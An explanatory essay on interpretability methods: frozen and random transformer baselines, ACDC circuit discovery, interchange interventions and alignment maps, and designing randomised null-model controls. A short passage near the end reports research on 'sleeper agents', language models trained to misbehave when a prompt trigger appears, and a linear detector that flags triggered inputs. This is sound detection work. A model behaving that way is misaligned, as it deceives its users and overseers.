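In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 and trained the input layer, output layer, positional embeddings and layer-normalisation settings. For images, the trained parameters made up 0.086% of the network. Their main claim was that a frozen transformer pretrained on text could match one trained fully on the new task, and they used random frozen networks as controls.

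*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that the main claim depended on a badly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table gives accuracy (%) on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), the same photographs converted to grey and read pixel by pixel, and nested list expressions (ListOps). The first two columns come from Lu and colleagues, and the others come from Rothermel and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate for each network.

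| Task | Random frozen LSTM | Random frozen transformer | Random frozen transformer, tuned | Frozen transformer pretrained on text, tuned | Transformer fully trained from scratch, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.9 | 91.7 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.4 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 10.4 | 36.1 | 44.2 | 54.7 | 62.0 |
| ListOps | 16.8 | 34.3 | 38.9 | 46.1 | 57.6 |

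With tuning, a transformer with all its weights trained beat both frozen transformers on every task. On the three harder tasks, it beat the random frozen transformer by 16 to 19 points and the pretrained one by 7 to 12. Rothermel and colleagues also corrected an error that had cut off long ListOps expressions, so the ListOps scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

The random LSTM did much worse than the random transformer, partly because it lacked residual connections and positional embeddings. Zhong and Andreas' study did not include this comparison. An LSTM with these additions reached 92.5% on MNIST, slightly above the untuned random transformer, but still only 16.7% on ListOps. Lu and colleagues note that a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about 92% on MNIST, so the untuned random transformer's layers added nothing there.

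Random layers can also do poorly on simple algorithmic tasks. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, with six random layers of the same width. The random layers did worse on copying, addition and a cellular automaton called Rule 90, in which each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and 0 otherwise. On the automaton, their training loss stayed at the level of guessing for 50,000 steps. The greater depth may be one reason, since deep random transformers did badly in Dong and colleagues' tests.

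### Random queries and keys in a trained transformer

Dong and colleagues froze the query and key matrices and trained everything else, which was 92% of the weights in one of their models. They compared this design with a network whose attention weights were random and the same for every input.

| Task | Fully trained | Random queries and keys | Same random attention for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
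| Lookup in a list, accuracy (%) | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Repeated lookup, accuracy (%) | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Wikipedia text, loss | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

Induction heads formed even though the query and key matrices stayed random. As with trained embeddings, the trained parts of the network can change which positions match by changing the vectors that enter the attention layer. They can't do this when the attention pattern doesn't depend on the input, which explains the failures in the last column.

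Dong and colleagues describe the model with random queries and keys as competitive at language modelling. Its loss on Wikipedia text was 3.07, compared with 2.78 when the queries and keys were trained, so its perplexity (the effective number of tokens it is choosing between) was about a third higher. On a second collection of web text, its perplexity was only 12% higher. Training the query and key matrices therefore helps with language modelling, but induction heads do not require it.

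### What it means to call a circuit learned

Training produced the lookup circuit in one of Zhong and Andreas' models by learning embeddings for which the random attention heads perform a lookup. With random embeddings and a trained output layer, the same layers scored only 17.7%. But it would be wrong to say that the heads learned to look things up, because training didn't change their weights.

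An attention pattern depends on both the vectors and the weights, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell these two cases apart. Finding the same pattern in a fully trained transformer is therefore not evidence that training shaped its query and key matrices. Training may well have shaped them, and Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully trained models learn the same mechanisms. To test this, a researcher could freeze those matrices at their starting values, train the rest of the model and measure how much performance drops. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the drop is small for simple lookups.

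Replacing a layer's weights with new random numbers can't show whether the network learned the old weights either, only whether it depends on them. Embeddings trained with a frozen random layer adapt to that layer's particular weights, so replacing those weights should ruin the model's accuracy even though they were never trained.

Zhong and Andreas also conclude that researchers may learn little about a model by inspecting its weight matrices without running it on realistic inputs. This is true of the internal matrices in their models, which are Gaussian noise and contain no information about the task. The full set of weights is more informative. For example, multiplying the trained embeddings by the frozen query and key matrices shows which tokens match in the first layer.

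The claim that a model's internal layers learned something is stronger when the model can do things that random layers can't, such as store many arbitrary labels, write coherent stories or do modular addition with only 16 dimensions. If a fully trained model does these things well, much of its success must come from changes to its internal weights. A wide two-layer model's success at adding numbers or looking up items in a list might not depend much on such changes.

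## Circuits and algorithms found in networks that cannot do the task

Zhong and Andreas' models could do their tasks once training had adapted the embeddings to the random layers. Some causal methods, which change a network's activations and check the effect on its output, find an algorithm even in networks that cannot do the task. This is surprising because researchers adopted these methods as a stricter alternative to probes.

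In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) distinguish two strategies. Researchers can look for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes, or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables.

### Finding a circuit by deleting connections

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a well-known method for finding circuits, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task in Makelov and colleagues' editing test, in which a model must, for example, complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana".

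ACDC treats the network as a graph. As described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and the edges carry information from one component to another. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the information with what the same edge would carry for a corrupted prompt, for example one with different names. It then measures how much the model's predictions have changed, usually by the KL divergence

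KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the original probability of each possible next token and *q* is the new one. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used a threshold of 0.03 for IOI. Suppose a model gives "Juana" a probability of 0.9 and "Kristi" 0.1. If cutting an edge changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.011 and ACDC deletes the edge. If cutting the edge changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037 and ACDC keeps it.

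Testing every possible circuit is impossible, because a graph with 1,000 edges has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subgraphs. ACDC instead tests one edge at a time, although *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that even this may be too slow for extremely large models. The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order of the tests. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) kept the threshold fixed, changed only the order of the attention heads within each layer, and got substantially different circuits. One likely reason is that some heads are redundant. If two heads do the same job, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes necessary.

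### One interchange intervention, step by step

Causal abstraction starts with the algorithm instead. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is two pairs of numbers, (*x*₁, *x*₂) and (*x*₃, *x*₄), here all 0 or 1. It should output "yes" if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The candidate algorithm computes *B*₁ (whether *x*₁ = *x*₂) and *B*₂ (whether *x*₃ = *x*₄), then outputs "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same.

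The network's first hidden layer has four units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

The sum *d*₁ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and *d*₂ = *h*₃ + *h*₄ does the same for the other pair. The remaining layers compute

*y* = ReLU(|*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)),

and the answer is "yes" if *y* is 0. (Geiger and colleagues print the 0.99 weights with a positive sign, but the network works only if they are negative.)

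An interchange intervention can test whether *h*₁ and *h*₂ together represent *B*₁ by running the network on a base input but replacing *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values for another input, called the source.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | Equal | Unequal | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | Unequal | Equal | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
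| Base with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source | Unequal (from source) | Unequal | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

Making the same swap in the algorithm sets *B*₁ to "unequal". *B*₂ is already "unequal", so the algorithm also outputs "yes". The agreement is informative because both inputs produce "no" without the swap.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. With *n* possible inputs, it is

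IIA = (1/*n*²) Σ 𝟏[network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap],

summed over all pairs of a base and a source, where 𝟏 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The tiny network has 16 inputs and therefore 256 pairs. Swapping *h*₁ and *h*₂ together gives agreement on all of them, an IIA of 1. Swapping only *h*₁ gives agreement on 176, an IIA of 0.69, so IIA also tests whether the researcher has found the right place. For larger networks, researchers estimate it from a random sample of pairs.

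### Alignment maps

Trained networks rarely store a variable in a few neurons of its own. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation:

*h*′ = φ⁻¹(chosen coordinates of φ(*h*_source), remaining coordinates of φ(*h*_base)).

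Distributed alignment search learns φ by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The alignment map φ is thus a trained model, like a probe, and as with a probe, it is unclear how much of its success comes from the network. Researchers usually restrict φ to a linear function that rotates or reflects the activations.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without it. They proved that an alignment map with perfect IIA exists for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that satisfies five assumptions:

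- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer is injective, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

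Since the inputs are countable, only countably many activation vectors occur in a layer, including those produced by swaps in earlier layers. The map can give each vector a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole vector. One coordinate then determines the value of any variable in the algorithm, and the other coordinates still contain everything else.

Swapping that coordinate produces a mixed code, partly from the base and partly from the source, which normally does not occur without a swap. The inverse map has to turn this code into an activation vector, but so far nothing determines which one. Some activation vector makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm specifies for this combination of base and source. Vectors very close to it give the same answer, so there are uncountably many such vectors, and the inverse map can assign each mixed code its own unused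 one.

The map therefore stores the algorithm's answers as a kind of lookup table. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data.

The theorem has to assume that the network does the task, so it doesn't cover random networks that fail it. The assumption is needed because φ⁻¹ undoes φ when there is no swap, which leaves the network's own answer, and that answer has to agree with the algorithm's. But a network that fails the task can still get a high IIA if every test includes a swap, because a flexible map can then set the activations to ones that produce the algorithm's answer. In Sutter and colleagues' equality experiments, every example included a swap.

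### Equality in a random network

The input in these experiments was four vectors of four numbers each, and the network had to decide, as the tiny network did, whether the two pairs were both equal or both unequal. The network, an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 units each, reached over 99% accuracy after training. For each algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones. The most flexible maps were reversible neural networks with ten layers.

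The first experiments used the trained MLP. When the algorithm computed both equalities separately, non-linear maps had nearly perfect IIA in every layer, with no advantage for the early layers. Linear maps did well in the earlier layers but much worse in the third, so someone using only linear maps might conclude that the two equalities are stored early in the network.

In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on the MLP with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps did worse on the random network but improved as the MLP trained, so a given IIA could be reached with a less complex map after training.

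The test inputs were new random vectors, so memorising the training examples can't explain the 80%. The map must have learned a rule that carries over to new inputs. Sutter and colleagues define the first hidden layer as a matrix times the input. With random weights, this 16 × 16 matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so the layer keeps all the information in the input. The map in that layer could then learn to compare the vectors itself and produce activations that made the random layers above give the right answer. Sutter and colleagues leave the reason for the generalisation open, but this would account for it.

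The theorem's lookup table was much harder to learn. For another algorithm, which stored the first vector unchanged and did all the comparing at the end, IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map, even on the trained network. The flexible map could fit over 99% of 1,000 training swaps, but no more than 55% of 1.28 million. A perfect map may exist in theory, but the flexible map lacked the capacity to represent it.

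### Networks built to use a known algorithm

Sutter and colleagues also trained MLPs to use a particular algorithm, so that they could compare the IIA scores with a correct answer. The task was to combine three equality tests, *P*, *Q* and *R*. One algorithm computes (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*), and the other computes *Q* and (*P* or *R*). The two always give the same output but use different intermediate variables.

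| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*) | The same | About 1 | About 1 |
| (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*) | *Q* and (*P* or *R*) | About 0.75 | Nearly the same as above |
| *Q* and (*P* or *R*) | The same | About 1 | About 1 |
| *Q* and (*P* or *R*) | (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*) | About 0.65 | About 1 |

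Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, while non-linear maps hardly distinguished the two. This is good evidence that linear maps can be informative, but the test favours them because the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map finds it easily. Ordinary training might store a variable in a way that linear maps miss.

### Indirect objects in random language models

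Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. They swapped half of the coordinates in a middle layer. The only possible outputs were the two names in the text, so random guessing would be right half the time.

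Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which fail at the task, had lower IIA than the random ones. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late training concentrated these small models' activations in a few directions, making the necessary information harder for the map to access. If so, IIA with a flexible map depends more on whether the activations retain information about the input than on whether the network can do the task.

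The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including step 0. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. Their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

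The scores were also not always perfect. Sutter and colleagues tested five differently initialised versions of the 410-million-parameter model and found no good alignment for one, although it had learned the task. They think better training of the map might have fixed this.

### What happens with new names

In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues used completely different names for training and testing. They then found no alignment that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. For the trained model, IIA was still perfect with a non-linear map and fairly high with a linear one.

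The reason is probably the embeddings. When they are random, a map generalizes poorly to new names, just as a probe does to new words. A trained model has learned what names have in common, so it can represent their order in a similar way for all of them.

The abstract's result of 100% IIA on random language models therefore holds only for familiar names. Testing on new names did separate trained from random networks, even with a non-linear map, which weakens the claim that causal abstraction can't separate them. In the equality task, however, the random MLP scored over 80% even though every test vector was new, so new test data help only if the map's shortcut fails on them.

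### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues studied a different problem, using networks that can do their task. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

For the circuit strategy, they ran every subset of nodes and connections as a separate network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. For the other strategy, they tested two candidate algorithms against all groups of neurons. Both algorithms had an IIA of 1, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways, counting only minimal mappings.

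Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

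Some of these interpretations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit from another XOR network. In one of them, a neuron computes "*A* or *B*", and in another the same neuron computes just *A*. The two differ only when *A* is false and *B* is true, which never happens here because *A* means that the inputs are not both true and *B* means that both are false. Judging by the thresholds that separate true from false, the 24 interpretations form six groups of four, and within each group every neuron has the same value for every input. The groups therefore give six different accounts of the circuit, though an intervention that forced *A* to be false and *B* to be true might also distinguish some interpretations within a group.

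All these counts come from trained networks. Méloux and colleagues also report several explanations in randomly initialised networks that happened to compute a logic gate, but they give no count. Those networks could do the task, so the result is not evidence about networks that fail it. When they stopped training early, at a loss of 0.1, Méloux and colleagues found fewer circuits and fewer interpretations per circuit than after longer training, so poor training doesn't explain the large counts.

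### Circuit searches on a reset network

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other circuit discovery methods on induction, the task of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They ran each method on a trained network and on a "reset" network that had lost what it learned and so could not do the task. All three methods reached a much lower KL divergence on the trained network, so their success depended at least partly on its ability to do induction.

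Of the two other methods, one ranks attention heads by importance, and the other, subnetwork probing, learns which components to keep. Both could also lower the divergence on the reset network when they replaced deleted activations with zeros. Subnetwork probing could do so to some extent when it used activations from corrupted prompts instead.

This is less surprising given that Ramanujan and colleagues made a random image classifier accurate just by selecting which of its weights to keep. A search that chooses which components to keep can likewise create behaviour that the full network doesn't have. ACDC has less freedom to do this because it makes one pass through the edges with a fixed rule.

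### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Circuits can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with random weights. Shi and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned three requirements for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example of the task.
- **Independence:** if the circuit is solely responsible for the behaviour, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it. The test measures whether the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's performance.
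- **Minimality:** removing any edge should noticeably change the circuit's performance.

The null hypothesis for minimality is that the circuit contains unnecessary edges. The researchers add extra edges to create "inflated" circuits, which they use to measure how much difference an unnecessary edge makes. When they test many edges, they correct for multiple comparisons, as Bennett and colleagues did in their salmon study.

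The inflated circuits are a null model from the same trained network, so comparing against them can show that an edge matters more than an arbitrary one, but not that training created it. The tests also don't establish that a circuit is unique. Two redundant circuits could both match the full model's performance, although the independence test should show that neither is solely responsible for it.

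### Should researchers use only linear maps?

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so. Probing researchers faced the same choice, and their solutions may transfer. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and others had already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal methods in 2024.

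The case for linear maps is mainly practical. Later layers can easily use linearly available information, and researchers using linear maps identified the right algorithm in the networks built to use a known one. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But they cite small recurrent networks that store one non-linearly, so a failed linear search doesn't prove that a variable is absent.

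Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. Under their definition, if any map is allowed, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. Putnam and Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy, arguing that a loose enough definition would make almost any physical system implement almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues respond by distinguishing implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

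They support this with 2025 work by Huang and others, who located variables using only linear maps and could then predict how language models would behave on variants of a task. But Geiger and colleagues overstate the difficulty of finding unrestricted maps when they write that reversible networks could not learn them. Reversible networks could not learn a map for the algorithm that stored the first vector, but they did learn maps for several others.

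### Stricter interventions, or several explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal tests. IIA checks only the variables in the proposed algorithm, whereas a full causal abstraction has to account for the whole state of the network. Researchers should have to show that any components an explanation leaves out make no difference. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because an entirely different explanation may need only one more node.

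Researchers could also accept several explanations at once, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic position, in which an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network.

A trained map can control a random network's output but predict it poorly. The map for the random Pythia model gives perfect control for names it was trained on, because it was trained to do that, but it fails on new names. Control through a trained map is therefore weak evidence unless it extends to cases that differ from the training data in a relevant way.

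### Which circuit claims are exposed

Sutter and colleagues' results count most against claims that rely on high IIA with a flexible, non-linear map. Such a map may perform much of the computation itself and can also hide differences between layers or between algorithms. They count less against claims based on linear maps, especially if the map still works for new names or objects, but those claims assume that the network stores the variables linearly.

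The results cast less doubt on the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small in 2022. GPT-2 Small can do the task, so it must have some mechanism for doing it, and Wang and colleagues studied the model's actual components instead of training a map to produce the right answers. The published circuit may still not be the only one, since Méloux and colleagues found multiple circuits in XOR networks that could all do their task. Training also may not have shaped every part of the circuit, since the lookup heads in Zhong and Andreas' models had random weights.

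A non-linear alignment map can learn to force the predictions a network makes after an intervention, but some other non-linear methods cannot. Li and colleagues, for example, altered the board represented in their Othello network using non-linear probes that they had trained only to predict the board from the network's activations. Because the probes never learned which activations would produce particular moves, they could not have learned to force the network's new predictions.

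## How to design and report a randomised control

Anyone who claims that training produced a probe score, a latent or a circuit has to choose what to randomise for comparison, and this choice can change the conclusion. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which covers 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data, calls the choice of null model one of the most consequential in the work.

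### Matching the null model to the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists most of the null models below and recommends that researchers report which one they used.

| Null model | Question | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully re-initialised network | Does the result need any training? | New activations for each copy | The weights may differ from the trained ones in scale |
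| Re-randomised network with the trained weights' mean and variance | Does the result need learned patterns, and not just weights of the right size? | New activations for each copy; only the final weights are necessary | It matches the size of the weights but not how they vary together |
| Trained embeddings with random blocks | Do the trained blocks add anything to the embeddings? | New activations for each copy | Random blocks can lose information, which flatters the trained ones |
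| One re-initialised block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? | New activations from that block onwards | Later blocks get inputs unlike any in training, so almost any score may fall |
| Random rotation of activations | Does the result depend on individual units? | One matrix multiplication on stored activations | A retrained linear probe scores the same as before |
| Partly trained checkpoint | When in training does the result appear? | Saved checkpoints, and new activations for each | An early checkpoint may already have learned the property |
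| Shuffled labels | Could the fitting procedure produce the score by itself? | Refitting on stored activations | An untrained network can pass too |

Rotation is the easiest of these to misuse. The researcher multiplies every activation vector *h* by the same random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which turns the whole set of activations without changing any length or angle. For a probe with weights *w*,

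(*Qw*) · (*Qh*) = *w* · *h*,

so a retrained linear probe can make exactly the same predictions as before, whatever the network has learned. Rotation is a good null for claims about single neurons, because each rotated coordinate mixes all of them.

A null model is also useless if the method cannot return a negative answer. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) had the language model Claude read the weights of small networks, some of them untrained. The prompt always allowed "untrained" as an answer, so if Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, it was guessing. One experiment used two kinds of untrained network, one with the software's default starting weights and one with the starting weights used in training, where all biases are zero. The second kind is the more exact control, but its zero biases could also reveal that it is untrained.

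You can't tell how strict a null model is from its name. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether changing a model's activations along a fitted direction affected its output because the direction encoded a particular cue. One null was a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the activations, which tests whether any typical direction would have the same effect. For the other, the researchers shuffled the labels, refitted the direction and repeated the whole intervention. The shuffled-label null was the stricter of the two and the one that discriminated.

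The study of biological models, by contrast, ranks a simple shuffle of embedding features as its weakest control and compares it to shuffled labels. A more demanding null used pairs of genes labelled by whether one regulates the other. The researchers grouped the pairs by how strongly the two genes' activity was correlated and by how many connections they had, with five levels of each, and shuffled labels only within groups. A model that had learned only the correlations would then do no better than the null. In the strictest test, a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of every kind of null. This guards against choosing a convenient null, but it will also reject some real effects.

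### Why initial and matched weights give different baselines

In Heap and colleagues' experiments, re-randomised networks resembled the trained model more closely than step-0 networks did, especially on the SAE's *L*¹ norm (a sum of absolute values) in larger models. The researchers suspected that the scale of the weights caused this.

A simple calculation shows how this could matter. Suppose that a token's embedding has length 1 and that each random block adds a vector of length *s* in an unrelated direction. After *L* blocks, the squared length is about 1 + *Ls*², and the embedding's share of it is

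1 / (1 + *Ls*²).

With 32 blocks, the share is 76% if *s* is 0.1 and 11% if *s* is 0.5. At 0.1, the network passes the embedding on almost intact, so a probe can easily read which word is present. At 0.5, most of the vector comes from the random blocks. If training increased the blocks' outputs in this way, the initial weights would give a higher baseline than matched weights for properties of single words, so a claim about such a property would look weaker against the initial weights.

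Heap and colleagues did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by rescaling each step-0 weight matrix to match the scale of its trained counterpart and checking whether the difference disappears. The match would still be incomplete, because independent Gaussian weights lack the correlations of a trained matrix.

The initial weights are the right control for the claim that training made any difference. Random weights matched in scale to the trained ones are better for the claim that the network learned a pattern, since a change of scale alone should not count as learning one. For a probe, running both controls takes little compute.

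### A Monte Carlo test with random networks

A single random network shows roughly what to expect without training, but not how much that varies from one random draw to the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a p-value from many random draws. The researcher runs the full method on *B* null networks, records a score for each, and computes

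*p* = (1 + number of null networks scoring at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

The score can be a probe's accuracy, how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, or the correlation between a saliency method's ratings and the measured effects of changing the input.

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself, whose score would be equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1 scores under the null hypothesis. Without the 1, a researcher who ran 20 null networks and saw none reach the trained network's score would report *p* = 0, which no finite number of draws can justify.

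With *B* = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null network scores at least as high as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With *B* = 100, three such networks give *p* = 4/101, or about 0.040. The p-value stays below 0.05 with four such networks but not with five.

The test is valid for any *B*, but if *B* is small, the smallest possible p-value may be too large to pass a correction for multiple comparisons. For example, BERT's base version has 12 layers, so a researcher who tests each layer separately with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could pass, however large its lead. The researcher would need at least 239 null networks. Alternatively, the researcher can record only the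 best layer's score for every network, trained or random, and run a single test, much as Gröger and colleagues did when they compared vision and language models.

Each null network has to go through every step that the trained one did, including any choice of layer or settings. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of brain recordings and small language models, avoids the problem of layer choice because none of its primary results depends on a layer chosen after seeing the brain scores.

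*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* slightly overstates the case in saying that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain when the null includes fully random weights. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty will still pass. A low p-value also justifies rejecting only the null that the researcher simulated. If the trained and random networks differ in scale, that difference could account for the result.

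How many null networks are practical depends on the method. For a probe, which takes little time to fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is right that these tests need not take much compute, since nobody has to retrain the network under study. But an SAE has to be trained again for each null network. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so 20 nulls would take about 240 hours for a single layer. Sampling more latents from one random network does not increase *B*, the number of null networks, because it shows how much latents vary within that network rather than how much random networks differ.

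### Comparing two trained models

For a claim about one stage of training, such as the claim that fine-tuning reorganised a model's activations, the relevant null is the difference between repeated runs of that stage, not random weights. Two runs of the same fine-tuning procedure differ somewhat because of random choices, such as the order of the examples.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses such a null for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. Tulu 3, a publicly released model, also has a later stage that trains on preferences between pairs of answers. The paper could not use the same kind of null for that stage because the release contains only one suitable checkpoint from it. The only available comparison was between two runs that used a different training method, and the paper treats it as descriptive. Using it as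 the null would assume that both methods produce equally variable results.

### Effect size over the null

The Monte Carlo p-value shows whether the trained network scores higher than the random networks, not by how much. With 100 random networks, a trained network that scores higher than all of them gets *p* = 0.0099 whether its lead is 1 percentage point or 30.

A trained network with a lead of only 1 point can easily beat every null network, because wide random networks with the same architecture often behave alike. If their probe accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a lead of 1 point is five standard deviations. The result would be statistically secure, but an untrained network would still reach nearly all of the trained network's accuracy.

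Dividing the lead by the standard deviation of the nulls therefore doesn't measure its practical size well. The result also depends on which control supplied the standard deviation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares probe directions with random-label and random-direction controls, and finds that the controls differ more in their spread than in their means. A lead of 4 points is eight standard deviations if the control's standard deviation is 0.5 points, but only two if it is 2 points.

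It is better to report the trained network's lead over the null in the original units, along with the average and spread of the null scores and a p-value to check that the lead isn't noise. Readers also need the score for guessing, so they can see how much of the accuracy above it came from training. Suppose guessing scores 50%. If the null scores 52% and the trained network 62%, training supplied most of the accuracy above guessing. If the scores are 88% and 98%, the lead is still 10 points, but training supplied only about a fifth of that accuracy.

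### Objections to randomised baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating random weights is a low bar, and gives a small example of how a circuit that does so can still be incomplete. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only *A* or only *B* reproduces the output perfectly. Either could outperform the circuits found in random networks, yet each leaves out half of the mechanism. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and play identical roles.

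An intervention distinguishes the partial circuits from the full account. If a researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only *B* predicts 0. A comparison with random networks shows that training changed something relevant to the score, but evidence for a particular mechanism has to come from experiments like this one.

A match between trained and random networks does not show that the trained network lacks the information or ignores it, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading of their own results. A high random baseline may also leave the test little room to detect learning. If probes on random networks score 97%, training can raise the score by at most 3 points, even if the trained network represents the property in a far more useful way.

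For some uses of a detector, it doesn't matter whether the information it relies on came from training. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector identified the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Someone who wants a warning system needs to know whether the detector works on new inputs and new models. They would need a random-network control only if they also claimed that the detector had found a learned representation of deception.

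*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. This seems right, since requiring 100 null networks for every first look at a model would slow research without preventing false claims. Barez and colleagues similarly think probes are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the network. The exemption should end when a paper presents the finding as a fact about the network. By then the researcher has usually looked at many layers and features, so the confirming test needs new data as well as a null.

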